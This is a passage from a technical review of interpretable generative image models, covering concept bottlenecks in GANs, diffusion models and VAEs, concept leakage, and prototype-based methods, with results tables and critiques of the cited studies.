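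To measure this control, Ismail and colleagues trained classifiers that recognised each concept in real photographs with at least 98% accuracy. For each concept, they collected 1,000 generated pictures in which the classifier did not find it, switched the concept on and generated the pictures again. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier then found the concept. The comparison models receive the desired concepts as an extra input.

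| Generator | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN (ACGAN) | 18.5 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| GAN with concept layer | 21.3 | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| Conditional diffusion model | 2.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Diffusion model with concept layer | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| Conditional VAE | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| VAE with concept layer | 10.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |

Generators with the concept layer did better in every comparison in the table, and the GAN's lead was largest with 40 concepts. But even the best generator added the requested concept to only about a quarter of the pictures. Success also varied widely between concepts. The GAN with the concept layer had a success rate of 53.7% for "male" but 8.2% for an open mouth, compared with ACGAN's 13.5% for an open mouth.

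A control experiment in the paper makes these figures harder to interpret. Ismail and colleagues trained the GAN without the concept loss, so nothing tied its scores to the concept names. Switching on a "concept" still produced the named property in 11.0% of the faces, more than ACGAN's 9.2%. Some of the measured successes may therefore be arbitrary changes that happened to alter the classifier's output.

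The researchers set "male" and "smiling" in 50 samples from the VAE, checked the pictures by eye, and judged that 87% of the outcomes matched. In the classifier test, the same kind of model succeeded only 14.3% of the time for "male" and 19.4% for "smiling". The classifier test is harder because it uses only pictures that lacked the concept at the start.

Adding the layer barely reduced image quality. On faces 64 pixels wide, FID, which measures the distance between generated and real pictures, was 9.1 for the GAN with the layer and 9.0 without it. For the diffusion models, it was 9.3 with the layer and 9.1 without it.

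The scores can also help find errors in the training data. Ismail and colleagues swapped the labels of two painters, Thomas Kinkade and Van Gogh, and added 1,000 pictures of cups containing water under the label "empty". When they set "Thomas Kinkade" in the trained model, it produced images in the style of Van Gogh, and its "empty" cups were not empty. The mismatch between score and picture pointed to the two faulty labels. An ordinary text-to-image model that drew a full cup for the prompt "empty cup" gave no such clue. This check only works for concepts on the list.

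Ismail and colleagues treat the concepts with the highest probabilities as the ones that matter most for a picture, but a concept can have a high probability and little effect. A probability of 0.95 for "young" determines which vector enters the next layer, which may give that vector little weight.

### Adding concepts to a finished generator

Training a generator together with its concept layer takes a lot of computation. The largest of these models, a diffusion model with 155 concepts, took 240 hours of GPU time. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni et al., 2025) avoids this by leaving an existing generator unchanged and training only a small addition.

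Their concept-bottleneck autoencoder cuts the generator at an internal layer. Let $w$ be the activations there and $G_2$ the part of the generator that turns them into a picture. An encoder $E$ translates $w$ into named concept scores $\hat c$ and an unnamed embedding $u$, and a decoder $D$ translates them back:

$$(\hat c,u)=E(w),\qquad w'=D(\hat c,u),\qquad x'=G_2(w').$$

The model is trained to rebuild the original activations and picture, to give scores that agree with the concept labels, and, when a score is changed, to produce a picture with the changed concept.

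The second method, the concept controller, needs no decoder. It trains only a predictor $\Omega$ that reads the concepts from $w$. To steer toward the concepts $c^*$, it searches for a small change $\delta$ that brings the prediction close to them:

$$w^*=w+\delta,\qquad \delta\ \text{chosen so that}\ \Omega(w+\delta)\approx c^* .$$

The controller is not a bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' sense, because the generator does not make the picture from the named scores and works exactly as before when there is no edit. Its explanations are post-hoc, like the directions found in finished generators. The search for an edit works like an adversarial attack on the predictor, so it might change the predictor's answer without changing the picture.

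Neither method needs real photographs. The generator supplies the training pictures, and an existing classifier labels them. If no classifier for the concepts exists, CLIP can label each picture by comparing it with the concepts' names. CLIP's labels carry a risk already seen in image classifiers, where its systematic mistakes became part of the learned concepts.

Kulkarni and colleagues report that, on two sets of faces and on the birds, their methods improved concept accuracy and steering by about 25% on average over earlier work and trained 4 to 15 times faster. The evidence on image quality is less clear. They cite an FID of 9.1 for Ismail and colleagues' generator, but that figure comes from faces 64 pixels wide, so it can't be compared with results on the larger pictures of CelebA-HQ. Their large user study supported both the concept predictions and the steering. The study matters most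 for the controller, since people can tell whether a face smiles or only the predictor's score has changed.

Later work has extended both ideas. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) places a bottleneck of user-chosen concepts next to a sparse autoencoder, again with labels from CLIP. The autoencoder's features carry some of the information that the unnamed channel would otherwise carry, and an analyst can at least look at what activates them. The same model can steer both image generation and text written about an image. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) applies the bottleneck and the controller to molecules, where the concepts describe a graph instead of a picture.

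### Can the unnamed channel carry named concepts?

A concept leaks in a classifier when its score carries extra information about the answer. In a generator, information can also leak the other way, when the unnamed channel contains a concept that already has a name. If a user then changes "smiling: 0.1", the picture still partly depends on a second copy of the smile information, which she can't see or edit.

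The orthogonality loss does not prevent this, as an invented example shows. The named vector for "smiling" is (1, 0, 0, 0) when the face smiles and (0, 1, 0, 0) when it does not. The unnamed vector is (0, 0, 1, 0) for a smile and (0, 0, 0, 1) otherwise. The two vectors are always perpendicular, so the loss is zero, yet the unnamed vector fully encodes whether the face smiles. In this example, the next layer weights the four positions by 1, −1, 2 and −2, sums both vectors' contributions, and draws a smile if the total is positive.

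| Case | Named part | Unnamed part | Total | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling face | 1 | 2 | 3 | Smile |
| Serious face | −1 | −2 | −3 | No smile |
| Serious face, "smiling" switched on | 1 | −2 | −1 | No smile |

The concept score is correct in every unedited picture, but switching it on has no effect. The loss that Madsen and colleagues use in Steerling-8B would penalise this case, because it measures correlation across examples instead of the angle between two vectors.

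Ismail and colleagues name concept leakage as a limitation of their design, and their ablations are consistent with this. Without the orthogonality loss, the GAN's success rate on faces fell from 25.6% to 19.9%. Leakage may also be one reason most requests fail even with the loss. Removing the unnamed vector does not solve the problem, since FID then rose to 44.1 and the success rate fell to 16.5%.

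The concept-bottleneck autoencoder gives no stronger guarantee. Kulkarni and colleagues reward edits that visibly change the picture, which discourages the decoder from relying on a hidden copy of the concept. But nothing explicitly keeps named concepts out of the unnamed embedding, and they did not test for leakage. One test would be to train a classifier to predict each named concept from the unnamed embedding alone. However, the classifier would also pick up overlap that is unavoidable unless the list of concepts covers everything that goes with a named concept. For example, if "beard" is not on the list, the unnamed embedding has to encode it, and a beard is strong evidence for "male".

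Information can also take other routes. Ismail and colleagues' design passes on a whole vector, computed from $h$, for each named concept, so the vector for "lipstick" could also describe the person's gender. The orthogonality loss does not compare the named vectors with one another. A U-Net's skip connections are another route, as is the partly denoised picture that each step receives, which already contains some of what earlier steps drew.

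*Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation*, a 2026 paper, argues that a bottleneck inside the network suits a single-pass GAN better than a diffusion model with many steps. Its model, CBDiffuse, denoises a compressed version of the picture that has separate channels for the concepts, so the concepts are part of what it denoises at every step. The paper reports that CBDiffuse steers the generation of faces and birds better than earlier work.

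*CoCo-Bot* (2025), which Kim, Lee and colleagues revised as *EnCoBo* (2025), drops the unnamed channel and makes the model encode everything relevant to generation in explicit concepts. Users can combine or negate concepts without retraining the model. It is an energy-based model, which scores how well a picture fits each concept. An earlier one, *Energy-Based Conceptual Diffusion Model* (2024), aimed to estimate how probable "black bill" or "brown crown" is in a generated nighthawk and to let a user correct a wrong colour. Dropping the unnamed channel removes one route for leakage, but a list of concepts doesn't specify every detail of a picture. The remaining details have to come from random noise or from extra information in the concept representations.

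### Concepts and prototypes in separate models

In *Exploiting Interpretable Capabilities with Concept-Enhanced Diffusion and Prototype Networks*, Carballo-Castro, Laguna and colleagues (2024) used concepts with both diffusion and prototypes, but separately. They trained a diffusion model to draw birds with or without chosen attributes. Judging the pictures by eye, they found that the model drew black wings, which appear in 41.4% of the training images, better than yellow wings, which appear in only 6.4%.

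Their second model is a version of ProtoPNet that predicts concepts instead of species, with ten prototypes for the presence of each concept and ten for its absence. It predicted the bird concepts with up to 88.0% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for an ordinary network. On a set of animals, a variant with shared prototypes came closer to the ordinary network, with 89.2% against 90.1%. These prototypes are not used to generate pictures.

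Generators can also help explain classifiers. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) connects the concepts a classifier has learned to a pretrained generator. A user can strengthen one concept and watch the picture change, for example as a bird's head becomes yellower. An unnamed concept is easier to recognise from these changes than from a set of photographs that activate it.

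### Prototypes that guide the denoising

*Prototype-Guided Diffusion* (Faye, Azzag and Lebbah, 2025) presents the Prototype Diffusion Model, which uses prototypes in generation. A small convolutional network turns each training picture into a vector, and the model picks the nearest of $K$ learned prototypes. The U-Net receives this prototype through cross-attention at its bottleneck while it learns to remove noise from the picture. Further losses pull the picture's vector toward its prototype and push the prototypes apart. To generate a new picture, the model uses a random prototype or the one nearest to a picture the user supplies.

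Cross-attention suggests that different regions could draw on different prototypes, but the design rules this out. Each picture uses one prototype, which serves as the only key and the only value. With a single key $e$, the attention weight of any query $q$ is

$$\frac{\exp(q\cdot e)}{\exp(q\cdot e)}=1 .$$

Every location therefore receives the same vector, whatever it contains. The prototype works like a label for the whole picture. Unlike ProtoPNet, the model does not compare parts of the picture with examples.

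The table gives FID scores (lower is better) on four datasets of small images. An earlier method, ProtoDiffusion, learns its prototypes separately and then freezes them. The supervised version of the new model assigns one prototype to each class.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | EuroSAT | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prototypes | 18.45 | 34.20 | 28.47 | 48.22 |
| ProtoDiffusion | 11.70 | 22.70 | 15.20 | 31.00 |
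| Prototype Diffusion Model | 8.10 | 21.30 | 13.50 | 25.40 |
| Supervised version | 6.58 | 20.32 | 11.29 | 23.00 |

Prototypes improved the pictures, but the comparison lacks a diffusion model that receives the class label but no prototypes, so we can't tell how much of the supervised version's gain comes from prototypes and how much from knowing the class. Faye and colleagues also argue that the best number of prototypes is the number of classes, which is ten for CIFAR-10. Their results don't support this, since FID (lower is better) kept falling, from 8.10 with ten prototypes to 7.70 with twenty.

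Faye and colleagues describe prototypes as an interpretable way to guide a generator, but they measured only image quality and variety, not whether a person can tell what a prototype represents. The model also has no projection step.

### Prototypes that explain a finished picture

Dey and Saikia (2026), in *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models*, use prototypes outside the generator. They trained a diffusion model on 11,860 breast MRI images and then applied three prototype networks to the scans it generated: ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and EPPNet, a variant of ProtoPNet with more diverse prototypes. They explain a synthetic scan by showing the training patches that its parts resemble.

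To measure faithfulness, Dey and Saikia first convert the similarities to the $m$ prototypes into influence scores $\mathrm{NIS}_j$ that add up to one. They then combine these with the correlation between each prototype $p_j$ and the matching region of the scan $x$:

$$F(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{NIS}_j(x)\,\mathrm{corr}(p_j,x).$$

EPPNet scored 0.1534, ProtoPool 0.1420 and ProtoPNet 0.0965. Dey and Saikia conclude that EPPNet gives the most reliable account of how the images arise.

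The formula can't support this conclusion because it contains nothing about the diffusion model, so an identical scan from a hospital would receive the same score. A patch may look like part of a training image that had no influence on the result, and testing for influence would require retraining the generator without that image.

The size of the score is also hard to interpret. Since the influence scores add up to one and no correlation exceeds one, $F$ can't exceed $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of prototypes. Ten perfect prototypes would score at most 0.1, and a score of 0.1534 is possible only with six or fewer. A network with fewer prototypes therefore has a higher maximum score, regardless of how good its explanations are. Finally, all the scans belong to a single class, so ProtoPNet can't learn which features are distinctive by separating classes, as it normally does.

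### An average picture of a concept

Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn (2026), in *Diffusion Mental Averages*, use "prototype" in its everyday sense of a typical example. They ask what a trained generator draws for a word such as "dog" if one averages over many attempts. Averaging the pixels of a thousand dogs gives a blur, so they average the activations in the U-Net's bottleneck instead:

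1. Start with 1,000 samples of random noise and the same prompt.
2. At each early denoising step, compute the average bottleneck activation $\bar A_t$ over all the samples.
3. Adjust each partly denoised sample $z_i$ to reduce $\lVert H(z_i)-\bar A_t\rVert^2$, where $H(z_i)$ is its own bottleneck activation.
4. Denoise all the samples by one step and repeat. After about half of the 20 steps, let the normal process finish.

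The samples first converge on pose and layout, then on finer features, and any one of them can serve as the average picture. Inserting the average activation directly would be simpler, but information from the skip connections makes the results inconsistent. The whole procedure takes about ten hours on one graphics card.

Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues tested 12 concepts, including animals, people, objects and abstract ideas. They compared their averages with those of D⁴M and MGD³, two methods for condensing image collections. In the table, "disagreement" is the average CLIP distance between ten prototypes made from the same set of samples, and "distance to samples" is a prototype's average CLIP distance to the 1,000 ordinary pictures in its set. A higher ImageReward score predicts stronger human preference.

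| Method | Disagreement | Distance to samples | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| D⁴M | 0.168 | 0.197 | 0.823 |
| MGD³ | 0.180 | 0.195 | 0.755 |
| Diffusion Mental Averages | 0.031 | 0.179 | 1.002 |

The averages were far more consistent than those of the other methods and slightly closer to the ordinary pictures. But the ten prototypes share one set of samples, so the first column doesn't show whether a fresh set would lead to the same picture. The main comparison also leaves out the simple alternative of selecting the ordinary sample closest to all the others.

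The pictures can reveal biases. Four versions of Stable Diffusion all produced a scene like a Venetian canal for "Italy". Two of them consistently showed men for "soldier", while a version for anime drew a female cadet. The average for "freedom" was the Statue of Liberty. These pictures summarise what the generator tends to draw, but they are not used in ordinary generation. The summary also depends on the settings, because stronger prompt guidance makes the samples less varied.

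A single average can also hide a word's less common meanings. For example, the average "fan" was an electric one. To show the others, Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues grouped the samples with CLIP and made one average per group. These averages often failed to match their groups because CLIP and the bottleneck organise pictures differently, so the team trained a small add-on to the generator, or a new text embedding, for each group. This improved the pictures, but they partly reflect CLIP's grouping and the extra training as well as the original generator.
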